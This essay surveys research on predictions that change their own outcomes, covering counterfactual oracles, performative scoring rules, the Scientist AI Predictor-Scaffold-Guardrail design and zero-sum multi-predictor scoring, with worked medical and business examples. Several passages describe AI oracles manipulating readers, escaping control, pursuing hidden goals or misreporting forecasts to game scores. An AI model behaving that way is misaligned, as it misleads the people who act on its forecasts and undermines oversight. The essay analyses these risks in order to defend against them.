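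Hospital managers also need to know the risk in use when a new model is about to change how doctors treat patients. Doctors could see the risks with and without treatment, while managers get a separate estimate, hidden from the doctors, of how many patients will die once the doctors have acted. The prediction needs to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after doctors act on it, only when the same number must both inform the decision and predict its result.

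## AI predictors that forecast a world in which nobody reads the answer

QRISK3 calculates a score from a fixed formula, so nobody worries that it will choose a number to influence a doctor. Some researchers do worry about this with more capable AI, including oracles, which only answer questions. People act on an oracle's answers, so it could influence events through the answers it chooses, even though it seems safer than an AI system that acts for itself.

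### How scoring can reward self-fulfilling answers

Suppose developers train an oracle by rewarding it whenever a prediction comes true, and someone asks whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that a respected oracle could cause the bankruptcy by predicting it, because investors would lose confidence. As an invented example, say the chance of bankruptcy is 99% if the oracle predicts it and 10% otherwise. Predicting bankruptcy would then be correct 99% of the time and predicting survival 90% of the time, so the reward favours the prediction that helps bankrupt the company, even though nobody gave the oracle a harmful goal.

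Only some kinds of training have this problem. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) compare training methods using diagrams of what causes what. In ordinary supervised learning, the model's output cannot change the answers it is trained on. But a stock-price predictor that keeps learning while traders use it is trained on prices set after traders have reacted to its predictions. The diagram for this case has a path from the prediction, through the state of the world, to the reward.

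Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that a system trained for accuracy could steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. They note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People could refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast said it would end in disaster, but that only favours forecasts that look good to their readers, who may be poor judges of a complicated future. Some forecasts of bad outcomes would also come true even though everyone dislikes them. A shareholder who hears that the market will fall is better off selling, and if enough of them sell, it falls.

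These arguments are about what a scoring rule would reward, and they don't show that any existing system behaves this way. They do give designers a reason to choose a scoring rule that doesn't reward influence.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get its highest reward by escaping human control, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answers would remove any reason to manipulate readers, but also any reason to answer well, unless the oracle could earn a reward in some other way.

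Their solution is the counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody sees its answer. A user asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit in three months, and the oracle produces an answer. Usually, the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and compares it with the hidden answer to set the oracle's reward.

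Let F be the outcome, o the answer and E the erasure. The indicator $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score to the true expected value of F. With the common choice $S=-(F-o)^2$, the expected reward is

$$P(E)\,\Bigl[-\operatorname{Var}(F\mid E)-\bigl(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

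Here $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$ is the average outcome when an erasure happens. Nobody reads o then, so o cannot affect the average or the variance. The oracle can therefore increase its expected reward only by bringing o closer to $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. If F is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the best answer is the event's probability given that nobody reads the answer.

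The oracle's reward depends on its answer only when the answer is erased before anyone reads it, so the answer's effects cannot change the reward. In the bankruptcy example, predicting failure would now be correct on only 10% of the scored occasions, so predicting survival becomes the better answer. The oracle has to answer before it can tell whether an erasure will happen. Otherwise it would have no reason to give a good answer when people will read it.

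Making erasures rarer shrinks the difference in expected reward between a good answer and a bad one, but doesn't change which answer is best. It also slows learning, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. The title of a forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, sums up the method in machine-learning terms.

The argument depends on an automated scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate. It also limits what people can ask. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people ask whether a medical treatment will work. The answers are useful only if someone tests the treatment when an answer is erased, so that the scorer has a result to compare it with.

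### The simulation with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke also simulated an oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, investors and consumers react. The company then earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. With v for the unread profit and q for the published forecast, the reaction function is

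$$r(q)=0.7v+0.6q.$$

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those forecasts fell to zero, which means that it learned to answer v. Its error on published forecasts did not fall to zero, because publishing v leads to a profit of

$$0.7v+0.6v=1.3v.$$

A forecast that stays correct after publication must satisfy q = 0.7v + 0.6q, which gives 0.4q = 0.7v, so q = 1.75v. For a company with an unread profit of 6, the possibilities are as follows.

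| Forecast | Profit that follows |
|---|---|
| None published | 6 |
| 6, from the counterfactual oracle | 7.8 |
| 10.5, the self-consistent forecast | 10.5 |

More training would not improve the published forecasts. If users asked about every company equally often, the forecasts would average 12.5 and the profits 16.25. If the developers instead repeatedly retrained the network on the profits that followed publication, its forecast for this company would rise from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5, and eventually approach 10.5.

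Erasure removes the counterfactual oracle's reward for influencing the company, but publishing its forecast still raises the profit by 1.8. The simulation shows which number such an oracle learns to predict. It can't show whether erasure would restrain a system capable of manipulating people, because this network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

### Imagining the unread world instead of creating it

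Random erasures sometimes deprive people of an answer they wanted. Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a diagram containing two versions of the world. People read the answer only in the actual version, but the same background events, such as a fire at the company's factory, affect both. The reward depends only on the counterfactual version, so the answer can't affect the reward through the actual world. This removes the predictor's incentive to influence the actual world.

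A twin network defines the right target but doesn't provide the outcome to score predictions against, because the counterfactual never happens. Developers can get that outcome from real erasures or estimate it with a model.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that learns a model of the real world from its observations. It then alters this model to create a planning world, in which people always see a blank screen instead of the answer. The oracle picks the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and displays it on the real screen, so real users get an answer every time.

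Holtman argues that forecasting a world in which nobody reads the answer suits questions about danger, because people who ask about future risks want to use the warning to prevent what it predicts. An oracle rewarded for being right about the real world might word its warning in a way that makes the danger more likely.

The oracle must predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests adding some random erasures after all. A more sophisticated system could learn from times when people received an answer to a different question, which told them nothing about the present one. But those people may have had less reason to worry about this danger, so the comparison could mislead for the same reason that untreated patients give the wrong estimate of the risk without treatment.

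### Why erasure gives the usual-care risk

An erased answer leaves people to act as they would have done without it. Suppose the invented hospital used a counterfactual oracle for its 100 patients. When an erasure hid the oracle's answer, doctors would treat patients as usual, and 27 of the 100 would die. The oracle's best answer is therefore 27%, the usual-care risk. In the notation for clinical targets,

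$$P(Y=1\mid x,E)=P(Y^{\pi_0}=1\mid x).$$

Doctors can still treat patients when the oracle's answer is erased, so a forecast free of its own influence is different from the untreated risk, which was 40% for these patients. To train an oracle to answer 40%, the hospital would have to leave all patients untreated whenever an erasure happened.

The counterfactual oracle therefore shares the main danger of usual-care models. Its answers are unsuitable for deciding on treatment, even though it has no incentive to manipulate people. In the invented pneumonia example, the oracle's correct answer for asthmatics would be 8%, because doctors who couldn't see the answer would still give them intensive hospital care. A hospital that used this answer to send its lowest-risk patients home would cause the same deaths as one using a usual-care model.

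Care on the erased occasions also doesn't fully match usual care, because doctors who are missing one answer may behave differently from doctors who never had the oracle. Doctors who normally rely on it may examine patients more carefully when the screen is blank, or they may have lost practice in judging for themselves. They may also have learned from its earlier answers.

### AI counterparts of the clinical targets

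The other clinical targets have AI counterparts. Suppose a company's engineers find a flaw in its software and ask an AI how likely attackers are to exploit it this month. The chance is 30% if nobody fixes the flaw and 2% if someone fixes it immediately. The engineers now fix half of such flaws in time, but in the years covered by the AI's records they fixed only a quarter. For simplicity, assume they don't fix the more dangerous flaws first.

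| Clinical target | AI counterpart | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | Harm if no one takes precautions | 30% |
| A risk for each treatment option | Harm under each possible precaution | 30% if left, 2% if fixed |
| Usual-care risk, as in old records | Model fitted to historical records | 23% |
| Usual-care risk, as practice stands now | Counterfactual oracle | 16% |
| Risk in use | Oracle that allows for the effect of its answer | 2%, if the answer prompts an immediate fix |

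The model fitted to historical records gives 23% because 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 2% = 23%. The counterfactual oracle gives 16% because it learns from cases in which its answer was erased, and those cases reflect how the engineers behave now. Both are usual-care risks, and they differ because usual practice has changed, as it does when doctors start prescribing more statins than they did in a model's data.

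The simplest way to avoid rewarding a model for influencing the outcome is to fit it to records. Everitt and colleagues explain that such a model keeps predicting as if its output had no effect on the outcome, even after deployment, when it may have one. This is certainly true of a formula like QRISK3, which cannot represent the people who read its predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it will always hold for language models. The training data contain no cases in which the model's own predictions changed the outcome, and none in which they should have changed it but didn't. The data therefore give the model no reason either to allow for its own influence or to ignore it. But they do include people discussing the effects of forecasts, and probably forecasts by earlier models, so the model could learn to reason about such effects.

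*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson et al., 2023) treats this as one of several ways in which systems that fit the training data equally well can behave differently after training. One system might predict the real world, while another predicts a world it doesn't influence. Developers who want a usual-care forecast from a very capable model may therefore need to do more than train it on old records.

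Developers might also specify the target in the question. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest asking Scientist AI, their proposed non-agentic predictor, for a probability on the assumption that people will delete its output immediately. This gives the usual-care risk. They also mention assuming that people will take a particular action to reduce the harm, which gives the risk under one treatment option. A developer could ask for the counterpart of the untreated risk by specifying that no one takes precautions.

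The phrase "no one takes precautions" can describe either an observation or an intervention. If a predictor treats it as an observation, it may infer that the engineers saw little danger and lower its estimate. Similarly, the death rate among untreated patients at the invented hospital was 28%, while the risk if nobody received treatment was 40%, because the patients who went untreated were generally at lower risk. A forecast meant to show what precautions achieve needs to specify the intervention.

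Some assumptions also conflict with everything the predictor has learned. The probability of an event Y, given a premise X, is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(Y\text{ and }X)}{P(X)}.$$

If the predictor's data rule out X, the probability conditional on X becomes zero divided by zero, and every answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that a predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to select answers that influence events. They recommend avoiding such inconsistent questions. Medical researchers face a similar limit when their records fail the positivity condition, for example because every patient of a certain type was treated.

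### Other predictors in the imagined world

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when an erasure hides one oracle's answer, people may ask another oracle. The user wants the expected outcome if neither oracle has any influence, $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E_1,E_2]$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. But the first oracle is rewarded for predicting $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E_1]$, the expected outcome when its own answer is hidden but people may read the other one.

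Their simulation can be extended to show how much damage this does. Suppose two counterfactual oracles cover the 26 companies, and people consult either one whenever an erasure hides the other's forecast. If the first oracle's forecast $q_1$ is hidden, people read the second one's forecast $q_2$, and the reverse holds for the second oracle. Ignoring the small chance that both forecasts are hidden, the best answers satisfy

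$$q_1=0.7v+0.6q_2 \quad\text{and}\quad q_2=0.7v+0.6q_1,$$

and the only solution is $q_1=q_2=1.75v$. For the company with an unread profit of 6, both oracles would forecast 10.5. Each developer trained an oracle to leave out its own influence, yet together the oracles arrive at the self-consistent forecast.

Users can avoid asking a second oracle, but they can't control other people's AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues point out that those systems may predict what a hidden answer would have been and act on it. An AI might also predict that similar systems will give answers like its own, so the best forecast could again be one that those answers help make true. The researchers conclude that assuming people ignore one predictor is probably not enough, and that developers should ask about worlds without any powerful AI.

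Such a world is hard to specify if, as Hubinger and colleagues assume, developers can give a model only observations, such as news reports, and not facts about the world. The model then infers what could have produced those observations. If the observations show people ignoring a powerful predictor, the model may explain this odd behaviour by inferring that a deceptive AI has already taken control.

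A random draw avoids much of this problem, for the same reason that randomised trials work. People could commit to not reading the predictor's answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. Chance would then explain why nobody read the answer, without implying anything else unusual about the world. But the predictor might still assign some probability to someone having tampered with the generator, and the draw doesn't address other predictors.

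To rule those out, developers could supply the model with reports of events that would hold back AI, such as a solar flare, a disaster that destroys chip factories or a steep rise in the price of computing power. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The events mustn't be too improbable, but they don't need to be desirable, since nobody is trying to bring them about.

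The danger of improbable reports follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that a malign superintelligence already exists and would fake whatever reports the developers use. If the reported event otherwise has a 10% chance, the reports raise the model's estimate that such an AI exists to about 9%. If the event has only a 0.1% chance, the estimate rises to 91%, because a fake is then the most likely explanation. The model would then mostly predict what that AI would write, which could be dangerous to read.

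Developers could instead ask only about a time before the predictor existed, since its answers can't cause past events. This restricts either the data or the questions they can use. A model conditioned on its own existence might also generate histories that lead to its creation, which would put a predictor back in the world it describes.

A world without powerful AI differs more from ours than a world in which the answer is erased. Predicting it would be a poor way to forecast next week's share prices, because AI systems trade shares and will continue to do so. Usual-care models in medicine likewise include the effects of the other prediction tools that doctors use. But Hubinger and colleagues mainly want predicted worlds as a source of useful work, such as the research that human scientists would produce over many years, and a sound scientific argument is just as valuable if the predicted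 world never exists.

### After someone reads the answer

Heitzig correctly objects that the premise of such a forecast is false once someone has read the answer, but a conditional forecast can be correct even when its premise is false. The company in the simulation would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast, even though publication raised its profit to 7.8. Similarly, 40% was still the correct untreated risk at the hospital where doctors responded by treating everyone. The objection only rules out using 6 to predict what the company will earn after publication.

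How much this matters depends on whether readers can act as if they hadn't read the answer. A doctor who learns that the usual-care risk is 27% can still give usual care, and the number will then be right. The founder in Heitzig's start-up example can't do this because her investors have also read the forecast. She wants to know how likely her company is to succeed now that everyone has seen the answer, which a counterfactual oracle doesn't predict.

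The objection has less force against the untreated risk. A patient who reads that her risk without treatment is 40% can still decline treatment, so the forecast describes an option that remains open to her. A forecast that assumes nobody reads the answer describes a situation that is ruled out once she has read it. This favours asking for a separate risk under each action when people have a decision to make. Reading the answer can still change other things, such as whether the patient smokes, but the forecast for each action is not conditional on her not having read it.

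A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it can still work as a warning. Suppose engineers read that a software flaw has a 16% chance of causing a break-in, and they fix it, reducing the chance to 2%. The warning was useful but less informative than it could have been, because the 16% already assumed that they would fix half of such flaws. Forecasts of 30% without a fix and 2% with one would have shown what the fix achieves. A low forecast that assumes nobody reads it could even lead the engineers to relax the precautions that made it low.

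Researchers who want to measure the effect of publishing a forecast need a baseline, which is the value if nobody reads the forecast. In the simulation, the effect on the company is 7.8 − 6 = 1.8, which can't be calculated from the published outcome alone. The objection doesn't apply to some questions, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid, because reading the answer doesn't change it.

Heitzig attributes the question about a deleted answer partly to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), but that paper proposes a different question for training: how likely would an event be if the AI were to output a particular number q? The premise becomes true once the AI announces that q. Asking the question for many values of q reveals the reaction function, but someone still has to choose which number to announce or, as Heitzig proposes, announce a set of numbers.

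## AI predictors that model the effect of their own answer

A counterfactual oracle's forecasts leave out the effects of people reading them, which readers may need to know. Some researchers would therefore let an AI forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as its training never favours one effect over another. For example, under the earlier rule B, doctors treat everyone if the announced risk is at most 30% and nobody if it is higher. The AI could report how many patients would die after each possible announcement, but its training would favour neither more deaths nor fewer.

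The safety of an AI predictor that models the effect of its own answer depends on how it is trained. The obvious method is to reward forecasts that match what happens, which favours forecasts with some effects over forecasts with others.

### What scoring on real outcomes rewards

Strictly proper scoring rules make honesty the single best strategy as long as the forecast cannot change the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that such rules can reward experts for manipulating events that their predictions influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examined how general the problem is.

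In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

$$r(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds a fourth forecast and gives the average squared error for each.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Average squared error |
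|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The AI gets its best score by forecasting a 100% chance of a bank run, although the actual chance given that forecast is 95%. A forecast of 10% would have been exactly right, and the bank would probably have survived. The AI scores better with the less accurate forecast because the score rewards making the outcome more certain as well as predicting it correctly.

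With squared error, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

$$p-r(p)=r'(p)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The left side is the forecast's error. The right side is the slope of the reaction function, r′(p), multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. The best-scoring forecast is therefore accurate only if it is exactly 50% or if changing it slightly would not affect the outcome. Under the earlier rule A, where doctors treat more patients as the announced risk rises, the formula gives the same error of almost seven points found earlier. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the reaction function is drawn at random under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome. In their simulations, errors above five to ten percentage points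 were common.

A different scoring rule can help when there are only two possible outcomes. If developers know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, they can choose a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as they like. But any such rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might forecast poorly where the reward for accuracy is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

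*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of the gap between it and the resulting probabilities. Suppose two patients receive the same forecast $p$ and have independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, each 1 for death and 0 for survival. The product $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$ then equals $(p-r(p))^2$ on average, which is zero for every self-consistent forecast and positive for every other. This removes the reward for making outcomes more certain. It also gives all self-consistent forecasts the same average score, so under rule B it would not favour 20% over 40%. This particular estimate needs two outcomes under the same forecast, and a single bank run provides only one.

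An AI won't necessarily find the forecast with the best score. In ordinary gradient training, each update moves the forecast towards the outcome that occurred, without accounting for the forecast's effect on that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training can settle on a self-consistent forecast, and that which one it settles on depends on the starting point, as in the earlier start-up example. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that an AI could still come to exploit its influence if it searches possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or if competition between companies preserves whichever systems score best.

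### Training without a stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a design that avoids scoring an AI on the outcomes of its released answers. A Predictor estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, which is ordinary code, decides what to release. The paper gives requirements and a safety argument for this design but does not report a working system.

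The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset D. Its target is the probability of an event y given the question's context x and D, calculated by Bayes' rule from a broad prior that favours simpler explanations. The dataset records measurements as facts, but it records a sentence from a website only as a claim made by a particular author, and the Predictor must estimate whether that claim is true. Bengio and colleagues do not want to train it to imitate human writing because it might also learn to imitate human goals.

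No part of consequence-invariant training may favour a Predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning towards preferred outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by comparing their errors after release, because the comparison could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. Developers may still add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, as evidence about how the world works.

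Checking that each forecast is accurate isn't enough, because accurate forecasts can still steer the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor announces a chance of going up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. If it announces 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above, every forecast is correct, but together they drive the number towards 5.

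Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance by imagining a reshuffling of possible futures, written σ, that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If J is the training loss and Q the Predictor, they require

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q),$$

along with a similar condition on each training update. In the example, one such reshuffling exchanges up and down. A Predictor that is itself unaffected by this exchange and announces a 75% chance of going up from −3 must announce a 25% chance from 3. The Predictor that aims for 5 announces 75% in both places, so it fails the condition. One that drives the number towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that developers would find it hard to certify the training requirement from the Predictor's answers alone.

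### A unique target for the Predictor, a choice for the Scaffold

To forecast the effect of an answer, the Predictor estimates

$$P\bigl(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{answer}=q),\ D\bigr),$$

the probability of y if the Scaffold releases the answer q. The "do" marks the announcement as an intervention, not as evidence about how sick the patients are, so the Predictor works out only what the announcement would cause.

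For the 100 patients, this probability is the reaction function r(q). Given the prior and the data, r(q) has one correct value for each q, no matter how many self-consistent forecasts there are, so the Predictor never has to choose among them.

The Scaffold makes that choice. It looks for a q that equals the Predictor's estimate of what will happen if q is released. If it finds several, it must choose using criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Under rule B, this criterion would select 20%.

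If no self-consistent answer exists, the Scaffold can announce one that comes close. At the earlier hospital, which treated patients only above a predicted risk of 25%, announcing 25% would be 15 points too low, while announcing slightly more would be only about 5 points too high. The Scaffold would therefore announce just over 25%, and doctors would treat everyone. If the hospital's threshold were 35%, the closest answer would be 35%, doctors would treat nobody, and 40 patients would die. In this case, minimising the prediction error also determines who gets treatment.

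Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold also checks it with a Guardrail, which is a Predictor that estimates the risk of a harmful event H. It compares releasing the answer with withholding it:

$$\Delta=\max\bigl\{0,\ \operatorname{logit}P(H\mid \text{release }q)-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid \text{withhold})\bigr\},$$

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and both conditions are interventions. If Δ reaches a set limit, the Scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose H is a patient's death and withholding the forecast means usual care, with a 27% risk. Releasing 40% under rule B gives Δ = 0.59, whereas releasing 20% gives Δ = 0 because it lowers the risk. A limit of 0.5 would block the first answer and allow the second. The method assumes that withholding is the safe default, which may not be true of a warning about an epidemic.

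### What the safety bound assumes

A trained Predictor will only approximate its target, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount over the whole deployment. They group possible Predictors into bands by training loss and prove that, at every stage of training,

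$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R.$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The proof is short once one assumes that such a C exists. The bound is reassuring only if C × R is small.

The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an AI escaping human control. In the paper's example, harm occurs only if the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If only 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues use this figure only to convey scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors could be strongly related, since a single misunderstanding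 of what counts as manipulation might produce all 10,000.

C may be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove it.

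The safety argument also assumes that the ideal Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail over the whole deployment, although many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. It does not cover deliberate misuse, malicious queries, agents built on the Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The guarantee covers only one Predictor at a time, and two counterfactual oracles could together produce the self-consistent forecast that each was designed to avoid.

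Under rule B, an honest Predictor would correctly estimate that announcing 40% leads to a 40% death rate, so an ordinary self-fulfilling forecast can arise without a hidden goal or coordinated error. Only the Scaffold's selection criteria or its Guardrail would block that forecast.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig proposes replacing the Scaffold's choice among self-consistent answers with a fixed mathematical rule. The rule would determine which set of probabilities the AI reports.

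Requiring that the probability resulting from an announced set lie within that set doesn't determine which set to announce. In the start-up example, 10%, 80% and 90% are each self-consistent, so the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet the requirement. These two sets have no member in common, so there is no single smallest acceptable set to report. The range from 0% to 100% also qualifies, but it gives the founder no information.

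Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "10% to 40%" might settle on 30% and act on that. Writing r(C′) for the probability that results when people act on the set C′, a set C is strongly self-consistent if

$$C=\{\,r(C'):C'\subseteq C\,\}.$$

However readers narrow down the answer C, the resulting probability is still in C, and every probability in C results from some way of narrowing it down. The subsets readers can narrow C to include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so C always contains the baseline probability without a forecast.

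The rule is to report the smallest set that meets this requirement. Let F(C) be the set of every probability that results when people act on C or any part of it. Making C larger can only add to F(C). Sets ordered by inclusion form a complete lattice, so any collection of them has a largest set contained in all of them and a smallest set containing all of them. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that F has a smallest fixed point, the smallest C for which F(C) = C. This argument does not require a continuous reaction function, unlike the proof that a single self-consistent number exists.

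The calculation starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly. In Heitzig's version of the start-up example, the chance of success without a forecast is 40%, and forecasting a wide range unsettles the founder, which pulls the result back towards 40%. The smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, but not 80% or 90%.

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. If two conditions hold, the smallest interval runs from the baseline a to the self-consistent value p* that one reaches by starting at a and repeatedly replacing the forecast with its result:

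$$C=[\min(a,p^*),\ \max(a,p^*)].$$

One condition is that the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises. The other is that any result of announcing a range would also result from announcing some single number in it. The pull towards 40% in the start-up example breaks the second condition. Without that pull, announcing 40% would lead to 31%, announcing 31% would lead to 23%, and so on down to 10%. The reported interval would be 10% to 40%.

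The first condition fails in medicine when high forecasts prompt effective treatment. Under rule A, the risk falls as the announced number rises. Suppose doctors give usual care when they have no forecast, which makes the baseline 27%, and act on the top of any range they receive. The interval from the baseline to the self-consistent number would be 27% to 28.6%. But a doctor could narrow this interval to 27%, and the risk would then be 29.2%, which is outside it. The general method still works and gives an interval of 27% to 29.2%. Under the same assumptions, it also gives an answer for the other hospitals.

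| How doctors react | Self-consistent numbers | Smallest self-consistent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: treat more as the risk rises | 28.6% | 27% to 29.2% |
| Rule B: treat everyone up to 30%, nobody above | 20% and 40% | 20% to 27% |
| Treat everyone above 25%, nobody otherwise | None | 20% to 40% |

The last interval is correct, but doctors learn from it only that the risk lies between the risk if everyone gets treatment and the risk if nobody does. They would learn more from seeing those two risks labelled separately.

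### Whether a fixed rule is still a decision

Any rule for selecting an answer, including Heitzig's, affects what happens. Heitzig describes a more even-handed version that reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set containing the baseline and every self-consistent number, which for the start-up is 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision.

Under rule B, that decision could lead to 20 more deaths. The smallest interval is 20% to 27%, so doctors who act on the top of the range treat everyone, and 20 patients die. The even-handed interval is 20% to 40%, so the same doctors treat nobody, and 40 die. Both rules are fixed in advance, without reference to anyone's welfare.

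Giving a range instead of a single number also affects the outcome. In Heitzig's model, a founder who is told her chance of success is "10% to 90%" has about a 41% chance, but she would have had a 90% chance if the predictor had announced 90%. An investor in a rival company might prefer that the predictor give the range.

Heitzig replies that the aim is to remove the AI's discretion, not its influence. A capable system that can choose between self-consistent answers could use that freedom to pursue a hidden goal. A fixed rule for choosing the answer removes that freedom, provided the system estimates the reaction function honestly. This improves safety, but whoever writes the rule then decides how to choose between the answers.

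For the hospital, I would rather see an openly stated preference for fewer deaths than a rule whose effect on deaths is accidental.

 

Patients and doctors can examine a stated preference and dispute it. This approach is harder to apply to the start-up, because the founder and her rivals would disagree about which outcome is harmful. The case for a neutral rule is stronger there, since it at least keeps the AI's developers from quietly favouring one side.

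Heitzig's sets could also help the Guardrail. If the AI reported a range for the probability of harm, the Scaffold could release an answer only when the top of the range was acceptable, and otherwise withhold it or refer it to a person.

### Forecasts for each action

Another way to avoid choosing between self-consistent numbers is to forecast the result of each action and let people decide. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 cases. If the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%, the government imposes social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise, it does nothing and many follow. No single forecast can be correct, but a predictor can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it.

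This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The second condition fails in the invented hospital because doctors there mostly treat patients who have worsened. The death rate among treated patients is 26% in usual care, but would fall to 20% if a forecast led doctors to treat everyone. So a forecast for "patients who get the treatment" would still depend on how it changes which patients doctors treat. The AI has to forecast what would happen if doctors gave the treatment to all such patients, as in prediction under interventions.

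Scoring these forecasts creates a new incentive to misreport, because the AI can influence which action people take. Hudson recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both chances honestly, people take the first action and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for the first action, people take the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

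Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and people always take the action that looks best. Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i=s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

A predictor no longer gains by steering people towards a more predictable action, because doing so raises every predictor's score equally. Suppose two predictors both falsely report 20% for the better action, so each scores zero. If one switches to the true 50%, and people believe the more favourable forecast, they take the better action. The predictor that switched then has an expected score of 0.22 and the other −0.22, so it is not an equilibrium for both to report 20%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium people take the action they would prefer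 if they knew the true probabilities, and that the forecasts for that action are honest. Any scoring rule that guarantees this, and that treats all actions alike, all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, must have the same zero-sum form.

Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the models learn from their influence on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the models got better at predicting the outcome of whichever action was taken but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

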